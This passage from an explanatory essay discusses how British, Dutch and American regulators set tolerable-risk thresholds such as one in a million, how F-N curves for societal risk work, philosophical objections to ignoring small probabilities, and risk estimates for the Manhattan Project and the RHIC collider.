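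The test favours safety because the employer has to prove the disproportion, and because a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory. How much more is unsettled. ONR says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account, and that it has no formula of its own. It starts from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry that suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. HSE likewise expected employers to spend proportionately more on higher risks, and wrote that near the bottom of the tolerable region it might not be worth spending anything.

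The broadly acceptable level is not an exemption. Neither Asquith's test nor the 1974 Act sets a number below which risks no longer have to be weighed. The courts have also held, as HSE reported in 2001, that "risk" in the part of the Act protecting the public means the possibility of danger, so nobody has to prove actual danger. HSE can decide where to send its inspectors, but it cannot cancel a duty that Parliament created.

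HSE did not always make this plain. In 1992 it wrote that below the level it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that "involved a cost", which comes close to requiring only free measures. The 2001 document is stricter and says that employers must reduce such risks too "wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so".

### A plant at 1 in 200,000 a year

An old chemical works might expose its nearest neighbours to different levels of risk, with the most exposed facing a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of dying in an accident there. That is 5 in a million, which is one-twentieth of HSE's limit for the public and five times the broadly acceptable level. The works may keep running, but under HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, its operator must make a site-specific case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The higher the risk, the more detailed the case must be.

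Suppose that 500 people live nearby and the operator cautiously assumes that they all run this risk. The expected number of deaths is

500 × 5/1,000,000 = 0.0025 a year

or 0.05 over the 20 years that the works will stay open. A better shut-off system would cut each person's risk to 1 in a million, which would prevent 0.04 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a value chosen only for illustration, the system is worth £80,000.

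If the measure costs £50,000, less than its £80,000 benefit, the operator must install it. If it costs £5 million, more than sixty times the benefit, the operator can refuse. A cost of £200,000 is harder to judge, because two and a half times the benefit is disproportionate but perhaps not grossly so. Multiplying the benefit by ten would give a ceiling of £800,000, but ONR's factor of 10 is for high risks and this one is fairly low.

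Suppose the operator installs the system. The neighbour's risk is now 1 in a million, and the operator can defend its precautions by showing that it follows up-to-date codes and good practice. Then an engineer notices that unloading tankers in a different order would halve the remaining risk, at a cost of £500. Over 20 years this would prevent 0.005 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £10,000. The operator has to make the change, even though the risk has reached the broadly acceptable level.

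A risk of 1 in 200,000 would be half the benchmark for a new nuclear station. It is also the risk from a dose of 0.1 millisieverts a year, on which the government based its limit for the design of radioactive waste disposal sites.

In the 2001 document, HSE advised planning authorities against most significant housing developments where the risk was above 10 in a million a year, and raised no safety objection below 1 in a million. Between those levels, at 5 in a million for example, it looked closely at how many people would live there, how vulnerable they were and how long they would be exposed before giving its advice. HSE could be stricter about new houses than about existing ones because refusing permission costs little compared with making an old works safer.

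### From nuclear power to every industry

By 1992 HSE was applying the approach to other major hazards, though not always with the same limits. In May 1999 it proposed a single framework for all the risks covered by the 1974 Act and received more than 150 responses. HSE reported that most were favourable and that none identified a field in which the proposed criteria would cause difficulty. Some readers had read the draft as instructions to employers, or thought that HSE was moving away from judging by risk. HSE changed the text to correct both impressions and published it in 2001 as *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

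The 2001 document uses one in a million a year as the guideline for both workers and the public, although its upper limits for the two groups differ tenfold. This level is very low for workers. In 1999–2000 the average annual risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even in the service sector it was 1 in 388,565, about two and a half times the broadly acceptable level. HSE said the upper limit would "rarely bite", and the average risk in all these industries was well below it, in the tolerable region.

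HSE also gave a new argument for the figure. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. HSE argued that many activities with risks this small together make the country richer and people's lives longer. This is a good reason to put up with electricity, but it depends on the benefits. It would justify electricity even if the risk were ten times higher, and it does not support a one-in-a-million risk from an activity that saves nobody.

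HSE described its upper limits as resting mainly on equity, the principle that nobody should have to bear too great a risk however much others gain. Below those limits, including in the broadly acceptable region, it relied mainly on utility, the balance of benefits and costs. So when HSE calls a risk of one in a million a year broadly acceptable, it is judging that the benefits of reducing the risk further would usually not justify the costs. That judgment does not explain why anyone may impose the risk on a factory's neighbours in the first place.

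HSE also applied the method to risks for which it did not use the one-in-a-million figure. It proposed figures only for the risk of death, to one person or to many in a single accident. For most hazardous substances at work, it lacked the data to convert a level of exposure into a probability of disease, so it set exposure limits substance by substance. It judged that some of these limits kept workers in or near the broadly acceptable region, but did not claim that they corresponded to a risk of one in a million a year.

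HSE also expected every employer to meet the standard of established good practice, whatever the risk estimate. A company that calculates a risk of 1 in 2 million still cannot drop a precaution that the rest of its industry takes. HSE said the figures were guidelines to be interpreted with common sense and were "not intended to be rigid benchmarks".

### "No danger" at former nuclear sites

The guideline did become a pass-or-fail test for one purpose, delicensing nuclear sites. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company with a nuclear site licence stays responsible for the site until the regulator is satisfied that there is "no danger" from radiation from anything on it. Delicensing ends that responsibility. Taken literally, the Act would never allow it, because regulators assume that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and all materials are slightly radioactive. The FDA had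 faced the same problem with the phrase "no residue" in a statute that gave no number.

In 2005 HSE defined "no danger" to mean that anyone using the site for any reasonably foreseeable purpose would face a risk of death of no more than one in a million a year from radioactivity above the natural background. The environmental news service edie reported that HSE thought a number more helpful than a phrase such as "very low risk". ONR later took over the policy without changing its substance. ONR (2021) reasoned that some sites must be able to qualify for delicensing because the Act provides for it, and that no amount of cleaning and monitoring could prove a site "completely safe". ONR took the figure from HSE's two documents on tolerable risk.

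The operator of a working plant may exceed one in a million as long as the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but the holder of a site licence who exceeds it must clean up further or keep the licence. Kathryn Kelly complained of a similar change in America, where a level that officials could ignore became one that companies had to reach. In Britain, though, the owner of a site at 2 in a million has broken no law, and remains under nuclear licensing and liable for any harm that the radioactivity causes.

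Inspectors work with doses as well as risks, and in its 2021 guidance ONR equated a risk of one in a million a year with a dose of about 10 microsieverts (0.01 millisieverts). By HSE's 1992 estimate of radiation risk, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 2 million, so the dose test is roughly twice as strict as the risk test. ONR put the average risk of death from natural radioactivity in the UK at around 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the one in a million level.

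International guidance is looser. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Assessment for the delicensing of a nuclear licenced site* (2025), cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency that a site can be released for any use if the people most exposed would receive less than 300 microsieverts a year. The agency considers it not cost-effective to spend more on reducing the dose once it is below 10 microsieverts, the level Britain requires every delicensed site to reach.

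The general duty still applies below that level. ONR expected operators to show that they had done any cheap clean-up, such as removing the foundations of a once-contaminated building, but did not expect them to spend significant sums.

Under the Energy Act 2023, a site could also leave licensing earlier, in the last stages of decommissioning, once its remaining hazards no longer require a nuclear licence and HSE and the environment agencies can regulate them. The UK government had considered asking ONR to reinterpret "no danger" instead, but decided against it, partly because the existing interpretation followed extensive consultation and legal advice and would be difficult to change. Unlike the FDA's numerical definition of "no residue", the British definition of "no danger" has lasted. It was still in use in February 2025, when ONR noted that the new provisions had no start date.

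### What HSE and ONR say now

In its 2024 framework, ONR reaffirmed the tolerability approach and wrote that the framework neither replaces nor contradicts HSE's 2001 document. ONR does not use the approach for security, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and plans ahead, and ONR does not think such a threat can be given a numerical probability the way many safety risks can. Its security inspectors instead judge the risk qualitatively from the current threat, the target's attractiveness and vulnerability, and the harm an attack could do.

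HSE's 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE says that the framework and its principles "have not altered and are still relied on". This statement appears in HSE's current account of how it regulates, which cites convictions from 2024/25. HSE adds that the framework is not guidance for employers, although some industry bodies use it in their own decisions.

In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework onto its website and did not intend to change the principles. It was also reviewing the guidelines that help inspectors decide whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. These date from 2001 and had received only minor updates in 2003. HSE based them on court decisions, so the review can change the advice to inspectors but not the legal test of gross disproportion.

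## Why a limit for one person does not settle the risk to many

The FDA's limit and HSE's broadly acceptable level both describe the risk to one person from one source, however many people the source could kill. One chemical plant might stand beside a farmhouse and an identical one beside a housing estate. Gas from an accident would travel equally far from both plants but kill more people on the estate. In the terms of *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, the plants have the same "extent" but different "severity". Someone living 300 metres from either plant would run the same individual risk, so a limit on that risk treats the plants alike.

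In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) puts this limit at 1 in 2 million a year. A reactor near a city and a reactor near a village could both meet this goal, even if the worst accident near the city would kill far more people.

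### How engineers draw an F-N curve

To compare such sites, a regulator needs to know how many people each possible accident would kill as well as how often to expect it. The F-N curve puts both on one graph. Suppose that engineers find three possible accidents at a plant:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 1 in 200 a year |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Toxic gas cloud | 100 | 1 in 20,000 a year |

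For each number *N*, the curve gives the frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* people or more. Only the gas cloud can kill more than 20, so *F* is 1 in 20,000 for any *N* from 21 to 100. For *N* from 2 to 20, the explosion counts too, and the two frequencies add up to 1 in 4,000. For *N* = 1, the fire also counts, which brings the frequency of any fatal accident to about 1 in 190. The curve therefore falls in steps as *N* rises. Engineers draw it on logarithmic scales because both deaths and frequencies can vary by factors of thousands.

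The plant's expected deaths are 0.014 a year, which is also the sum of *F* for every *N* from 1 to 100. So a plant whose curve is below another's at every point has fewer expected deaths. If the curves cross, readers can't tell at a glance which plant has more.

A limit on societal risk is a line on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, gives the general form as

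*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^α

where *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −α. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and engineers call the line "risk neutral". If α is 2, the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, and they call the line "risk averse".

The British nuclear safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed a line of this kind for reactors in 1967, although he plotted the radioactive iodine an accident would release rather than the number of deaths. F-N charts are now used well beyond nuclear power. According to the trade-journal article *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, they are the most widely used societal risk criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

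### HSE's 50-death criterion

HSE's 2001 document proposed one limit for accidents that kill many people. Under this limit, the risk from a single major industrial activity is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example passes because its only accident of that size has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year.

HSE based the limit on the plants at Canvey Island. It had published the risks they posed to individual residents in 1978. Parliament discussed the studies of the plants, and ministers judged that the risk of a major accident was just tolerable after improvements. An official committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods. The figure comes from a political decision about one group of plants, not from the value of the lives at stake.

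HSE warned that the limit applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. HSE also set the limit for only one number of deaths, and referred readers to a separate discussion of how to extrapolate to others.

Inspectors enforce this limit less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE's guidance on ALARP decisions describes a policy under which inspectors do not enforce improvements where the risk is purely societal. Under this policy, operators should voluntarily take measures of low or reasonable cost, and larger improvements may have to wait until old equipment needs replacing. Yet HSE's solicitor advised that the number of people who could die "in one go" should always count when inspectors judge whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the size of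 a possible accident can increase what an operator ought to spend, but a plant whose only problem is its societal risk may face no enforcement.

### The Dutch limits and their legal status

The usual figures for hazardous sites in the Netherlands are a risk of 1 in a million a year for an individual and, for groups, a frequency of

*F*(*N*) = 1/1,000 ÷ *N*²

a year. The group line has a slope of −2. For accidents that kill 50 or more, it gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit.

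The two Dutch figures never had the same legal force. Before 2024, group risk had only an "orientation value", not a hard legal limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide by the country's public safety institute, NIPV. A plant that exceeded this value was therefore not automatically unlawful.

The Environment and Planning Act changed the approach when it came into force on 1 January 2024. *Environment and Planning Act*, an article by the engineering consultancy Witteveen+Bos, describes group risk as a concept from the previous policy that was too abstract for residents and officials to understand easily. The new system uses "attention areas", which show where people inside buildings near a hazard need additional protection, as the infrastructure ministry (IenW) describes in *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023).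 The Dutch group formula was not a binding limit under the old law, and it may not have kept even its former status under the new one.

### A town of one million people

The earlier comparison between a factory that emits a harmful fume and one that might explode also applies on a larger scale, to a town of one million residents. In case A, a pollutant gives each resident an independent 1 in a million risk of death each year. In case B, an explosion that would kill every resident has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year. In both cases, each resident's risk is at HSE's broadly acceptable level, and the expected number of deaths is one a year.

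In case A, nobody dies in about 37 per cent of years, one person dies in another 37 per cent, and two or more die in the remaining 26 per cent. The chance of ten or more deaths in a year is about 1 in 9 million.

HSE's 50-death criterion can be extended to case B by choosing a slope. With a slope of −1, *C* is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, so an accident that kills a million people may happen no more than

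0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

Case B is a hundred times too frequent. The Dutch line allows such an accident only once in 10^15 years, so by that standard case B is a billion times too frequent.

| Deaths in one accident | HSE's point, extended with slope −1 | HSE's point, extended with slope −2 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
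| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 10^15 |

The line with a slope of −1 gives large accidents no extra weight. As Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines*, every single event on such a line has the same product of frequency and deaths. So the number of people who would die at once is not why the line rejects case B. If the line is extended down to single deaths, a use HSE did not intend, it allows one death every hundred years. Case A causes about one a year, so it is also a hundred times too frequent.

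Both cases fail because the line is the same height whatever the size of the town. A limit of 1 in a million for each resident allows 0.01 expected deaths a year in a town of 10,000 and one a year in a town of a million. The line with a slope of −1 allows a single type of accident to cause 0.01 expected deaths a year in either town. So a regulator who wants to limit the total harm from a plant has a reason to look beyond individual risk, even without any special concern about disasters.

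The Dutch line does add such a concern. If the line were extended to single deaths, the pollutant in case A would be a thousand times more frequent than it allows, and the explosion in case B a billion times more frequent. By this measure, the explosion is a million times worse than the pollutant, although the expected deaths are the same.

None of these figures for a million deaths is an established limit, and limits for events that could kill everyone need their own justification. Extending HSE's point that far means multiplying the number of deaths by 20,000, and the ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island made no decision about accidents of that size. The Dutch figure is a period about 70,000 times the age of the universe, which is too long for any accident record to test.

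### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The textbook's reason for the steeper line is public aversion to accidents with many deaths. According to TU Delft, people may value losing 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 separate traffic deaths. HSE likewise gave more weight to the consequences of hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area. It thought society rejects some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

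A better reason is that a large accident causes harm beyond the deaths. NIPV describes group risk as a measure of social disruption. A town that loses 1,000 people over many years can keep its hospital and schools running, and the bereaved have neighbours to help them. If the same number die in a day, the survivors may lose those services and that help too. This argument does not assume that a life is worth more when others die at the same time.

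Public aversion by itself is a poor guide to the slope, because people react to more than the number of deaths. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The historical risk of such activities was low, but the government introduced the kind of licensing system it normally kept for hazards like explosives and nuclear plants. HSE said this was because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures. A steeper F-N line would not reflect this concern, since the graph shows neither the victims' ages nor who was responsible for them.

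Taken literally as a measure of harm, a slope of −2 also makes one accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as a million separate deaths, because 1,000² is a million. A government that believed this would spend as much to prevent the accident as to prevent a million deaths on the roads. Social disruption could justify some extra spending, but it is hard to see how it could make each death in the accident count a thousand times as much as a death on the roads.

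HSE also had a more direct way to account for aversion. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million when comparing costs and benefits, and thought higher values appropriate for risks to which people were especially averse. People can see and dispute a higher value more easily than the weight implied by the slope of a line.

### How F-N lines can contradict themselves

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) made the more basic objection that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, whatever one thinks about large accidents. Two invented examples show how this can happen with a limit line extended from HSE's point at a slope of −1.

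Suppose a refinery has only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year. Its expected deaths are 0.0125 a year. It fails the test because its curve crosses the limit line near 50 deaths, even though the curve is far below the line everywhere else. A gas terminal has many possible accidents, which would kill from 1 to 1,000 people, and its curve is 1 per cent below the line along its whole length. It passes, although its expected deaths are about 0.074 a year, nearly six times the refinery's.

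The second example, which shows an inconsistency, is a company choosing between two designs for a plant:

- Design X has one possible accident, which would kill 10 people, with a frequency of 1.5 in 1,000 a year. The line allows 1 in 1,000.
- Design Y has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people, with a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 a year. The line allows 1 in 10,000.

Both designs fail. Now suppose the company will toss a coin to decide which to build. Before the toss, the chance of building Y is only one half, so the frequency of an accident that kills 100 is 0.75 in 10,000 a year. The frequency of an accident that kills 10 or more is half of X's frequency plus half of Y's, or about 0.8 in 1,000. Both figures are below the line, so the plan passes. The regulator would then approve the coin toss while knowing that whichever plant is built will be intolerable.

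No company would choose a design like this, but the same problem can arise when engineers are unsure which of two models of a plant is correct. The plant may be above the line under each model but below it when the two are averaged.

Evans and Verlander proposed choosing the option with the lowest expected disutility. A regulator would assign each outcome a number for how bad it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability and add up the results. If that number is the number of deaths, design X, design Y and the coin toss all score 0.015. A coin toss between two options can never score better than both of them, because its score is the average of theirs.

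The method also avoids the contradiction if a regulator gives large accidents extra weight by treating harm as growing somewhat faster than the number of deaths. Evans and Verlander's objection is therefore to drawing a line that a curve may not cross, and it does not settle how much weight a disaster should have.

HSE's 2001 document suggests a possible reply. HSE admitted that F-N curves had drawbacks but called them "a helpful tool if used sensibly", given the lack of alternatives. It noted that combining different risks may require weights on which nobody agrees, such as how much a child's death should count compared with an elderly person's, or how much harm to future generations should count. Expected disutility cannot be calculated without such weights, but an F-N line also gives some accidents more weight than others, so using one does not avoid having to choose weights.

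HSE's principle of equity is a stronger argument for keeping a limit on societal risk, at least as a signal that a plant needs closer study. Minimising expected disutility puts no upper limit on the risk that people may have to bear for others' benefit, unless the regulator adds one or gives unfairness its own weight. The contradictions matter most when a regulator uses the societal limit to rank designs or to make a final decision about a plant whose risk is close to it.

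### How the verdict depends on dividing up the risks

Any limit for a single source depends on what counts as one source. For the 50-death criterion, HSE counts all the chemical plant that one company controls at one location as a single activity. It also counts a cross-country pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods as a single activity.

Suppose five companies have sites next to each other, each with a 1 in 6,000 chance a year of an accident that would kill 50 people. Each site passes. If one company bought all five, the combined frequency would be about 1 in 1,200 and the site would fail, although the people nearby would be in no more danger. HSE took the figure from a group of plants at Canvey Island and then applied it to each company's site separately. Each site in a similar group elsewhere could therefore pass, while the group as a whole exposed its neighbours to several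 times the risk that ministers had called just tolerable.

Some charts used for dams can have a similar problem. The US Bureau of Reclamation uses f-N charts, in which the small *f* usually stands for the frequency of one event instead of a running total. If an engineer splits one failure mode into two, each with half the frequency, both new points sit lower on the chart than the original. On an F-N curve, the two frequencies would still add up to the same total.

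Limits on individual risk can be avoided in the same way. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, repeat an example by the philosopher Martin Smith. A house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and the same chance of containing another, but it can't contain both. If the owner may ignore any probability below 1 in 15,000, he can ignore each type separately but not asbestos as a whole, because the chance that the house contains either type is 1 in 10,000.

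Small risks also add up over time. Adler notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back a "100-year flood", one whose level has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. If the chance is the same every year, someone who lives behind such a levee for 70 years has about a 50 per cent chance of seeing one of the larger floods that its designers ignored.

### Whether any probability is small enough to ignore

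Philosophers have asked whether a rational decision-maker should ever disregard a risk just because it is small. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish two definitions of such a *de minimis* risk. Martin Peterson, in a 2002 paper, defines it as one with a probability below some threshold, however bad the outcome. Fiksel uses the expected value, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be. In case B, a regulator who ignores any event with a probability of 1 in a million a year or less can ignore the destruction of the town, but one who uses Fiksel's definition has to count it as one expected death a year.

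Peterson considered three ways to set the threshold and rejected them all:

- **The natural level.** A man-made risk would be negligible if it were no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But radon, a natural radioactive gas, is a serious danger, and some man-made risks have no natural equivalent.
- **The limit of detection.** A risk would be negligible if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Peterson answered with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. If the chance was almost zero before, the victims are easy to identify. If it was 1 per cent, about 5 of every 15 deaths are due to the substance, but nobody can say which. If it was 10 per cent, the extra deaths may be lost in random variation. The substances are equally dangerous, but only some of the harm is detectable.
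- **A specific number.** Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001 per cent higher.

His own solution was a vague threshold. People can recognize a tall man without agreeing on exactly how tall is tall, and they can likewise agree that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10^12 is negligible while disagreeing about 1 in a million. A vague threshold avoids the complaint that any exact number is arbitrary, but it does not help a regulator decide cases close to the threshold, and the arguments about one in a million concern those cases.

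Lundgren and Stefánsson replied that even a vague threshold must depend on how many people are exposed. If the world had 10^20 inhabitants, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10^12 to each of them would cause about 100 million deaths. It seems less absurd to ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 to each person in a village of 100, which amounts to 0.01 expected deaths.

Once the threshold depends on population, somebody has to decide which population to use. Suppose a chemical gives everyone in a country of 50 million a 1 in a million lifetime risk of death, and the country has 1,000 districts of equal population. Each district council would expect 0.05 deaths and might reasonably call the risk negligible. Nationally, the chemical would kill about 50 people, and almost certainly at least one. If every council followed the same reasonable rule, together they would ignore all of these deaths.

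A threshold applied locally ignores too much, but applying it to the whole country would require the analysis that the threshold was meant to avoid. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a country-wide threshold has to cover future generations and the other chemicals that regulators are likely to approve, which no real regulator can predict.

Adler reached a similar conclusion by another route. He considered a perfectly rational official who wants to produce the best results for people's welfare. For any event *O*, such as the explosion in case B, the official would value a policy at

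*P* × (welfare if *O* happens) + (1 − *P*) × (welfare if it does not)

where *P* is the probability of *O* under that policy. As *P* falls, the event matters less, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops mattering. At a probability of 1.1 in a million the explosion contributes 1.1 expected deaths a year, and at 0.9 in a million it contributes 0.9. A rule that ignores everything below one in a million would turn the 0.9 into zero. Adler argued that moral theories based on health or on rights give an ideal official no better reason for a threshold.

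A threshold can even stop an analyst from favoring a safer option that has no drawbacks. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst who ranks playground paints by health risk. Two paints are identical except that one would cause cancer in children with a very rare genetic condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the analyst must call the paints equally good, even though the safer one is never worse and is sometimes better.

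### The best defence of ignoring small risks

Adler thought the most promising defence of thresholds is that no real official is perfectly rational. Studying a risk takes time that the official could spend on a larger one. Some omissions are also unavoidable, because infinitely many curves could describe how a chemical's effect changes with dose, and an analyst has to leave out nearly all of them whatever the threshold. A threshold is then a shortcut, and a regulator should judge it by how much effort it saves and how many bad decisions it causes.

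Adler did not claim that existing thresholds pass this test, and he found no good method for telling which shortcuts are worth their errors. He also doubted that a clear number makes officials easier to supervise, since a company and its critics can still dispute the risk estimate compared with that number.

Another defence of the threshold is that small risks may cost more to remove. Lundgren and Stefánsson credit Mumpower with observing that if very small risks are expensive enough to eliminate, a threshold may lead to the same decision as a full comparison of costs and benefits. Whether they are that expensive depends on the case, and the playground paint example shows that a tiny risk can be cheap to avoid. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to Aven and Seif's defence of the threshold as a useful way of handling risk in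 practice.

Smith tried to rescue the principle by proposing that people could ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A very late bus needs one, but a good hand of cards does not, even if it is rare. This solves the asbestos problem because finding one type of asbestos or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so dividing the risk makes no difference.

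But abnormal events can be the worst ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of radon, which is most dangerous at its most unusual concentrations. In the town of a million, a random death from the pollutant might need no special explanation, but an explosion that killed everybody certainly would. Smith's rule could therefore let a regulator ignore the explosion in case B while taking the pollutant in case A seriously.

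Adler's defence is more convincing if the threshold is used only to decide how closely to study a risk. HSE uses its broadly acceptable level in roughly this way, since an operator whose risks fall below it would still have to choose the safer of two equally good paints. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish accepting a risk after considering it from not considering it at all. Their objections apply more directly to the exemptions the FDA wanted for its two dyes, where a calculated risk below one in a million was meant to settle the legal question.

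A regulator can also do better than the district councils without predicting the whole future. It can take the extra step of multiplying each person's risk by the number of people exposed. American agencies considered the expected number of cancers when deciding which small risks to leave alone. To catch risks that add up, the regulator would also have to keep a running total of the risk from sources it has already approved.

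## Limits proposed for accidents that could kill everyone

A 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent wrote that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable such a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. The few figures people have named come from a wartime weapons project, a dispute over particle colliders and plans to bring rock back from Mars.

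### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that its heat might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea, and that the reaction might spread around the planet. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly* about Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that Compton had decided the project should proceed only if calculations put the chance of such a disaster below three in a million. Kent adds that, in Buck's account, the calculated figure was slightly lower.

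About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton had a strong reason to accept that risk, because he and Robert Oppenheimer feared Germany would build the bomb first. The figure was a judgment about that emergency and would not apply to an ordinary experiment.

The source of the calculated figure is unclear. The surviving Los Alamos analysis dates from 1946, a year after the first test. The physicists who wrote it found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei could supply it, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had too little experimental support. But they gave no probability of catastrophe, and Kent found nothing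 in their results from which to derive one.

In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the wartime work, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew by the time of the first test that the atmosphere could not catch fire, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would end all life.

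Kent still thinks Compton probably said what Buck reported, since Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. His silence is weak evidence, because the article caused no controversy that would have pressed him to reply. At best, the figure is Compton's recollection, some fourteen years later, of a limit he had set in wartime. It is close to the FDA's one in a million, but Buck published it eighteen years before the FDA's rule, and no known document connects the two.

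### The safety reports for the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says that the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to calm them, brought up a different danger, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments led to a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the danger in a report dated 28 September 1999.

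A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. Kent lists five things that must all be true before one could destroy the Earth:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can have a negative charge. Nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet.
3. The collider can produce negative strangelets.
4. A strangelet can survive the collisions that slow it down in ordinary matter.
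5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another until it has consumed the planet.

Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Wilczek and his colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and they saw no reason to delay the collider.

They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, relied on evidence from exploding stars, reasoning that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were destroying stars at any significant rate. Both groups used these observations to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years, or about 200 billion collisions. The last column of the table shows each bound multiplied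 by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Risk is below | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The true risk may well be zero, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected that both groups had at first presented the bounds as reassuring enough without the theory. To test this, he asked whether anyone would go ahead knowing the true risk was as high as the bound. He thought it clear that the government would never have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without a step like that, a 1 in 50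 million chance of killing everyone looks no worse than the same chance of killing one person.

The physicists had also misread their own numbers. The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, a bound of 1 in 50 million per decade adds up to 1, so it no longer rules out near-certain destruction. In the first version of the Brookhaven report, Wilczek and his colleagues wrote that their most cautious bound, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error".

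In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how they had come to write this. On the most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e^−10,000, which is practically zero, so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the collider's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be

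e^−1 ≈ 37 per cent

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk at the collider but is poor evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors refined their calculation, which lowered the bounds tenfold to the figures in the table. They also removed the reassuring phrases, declined to say what risk would be acceptable and relied on the theory. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version of the paper.

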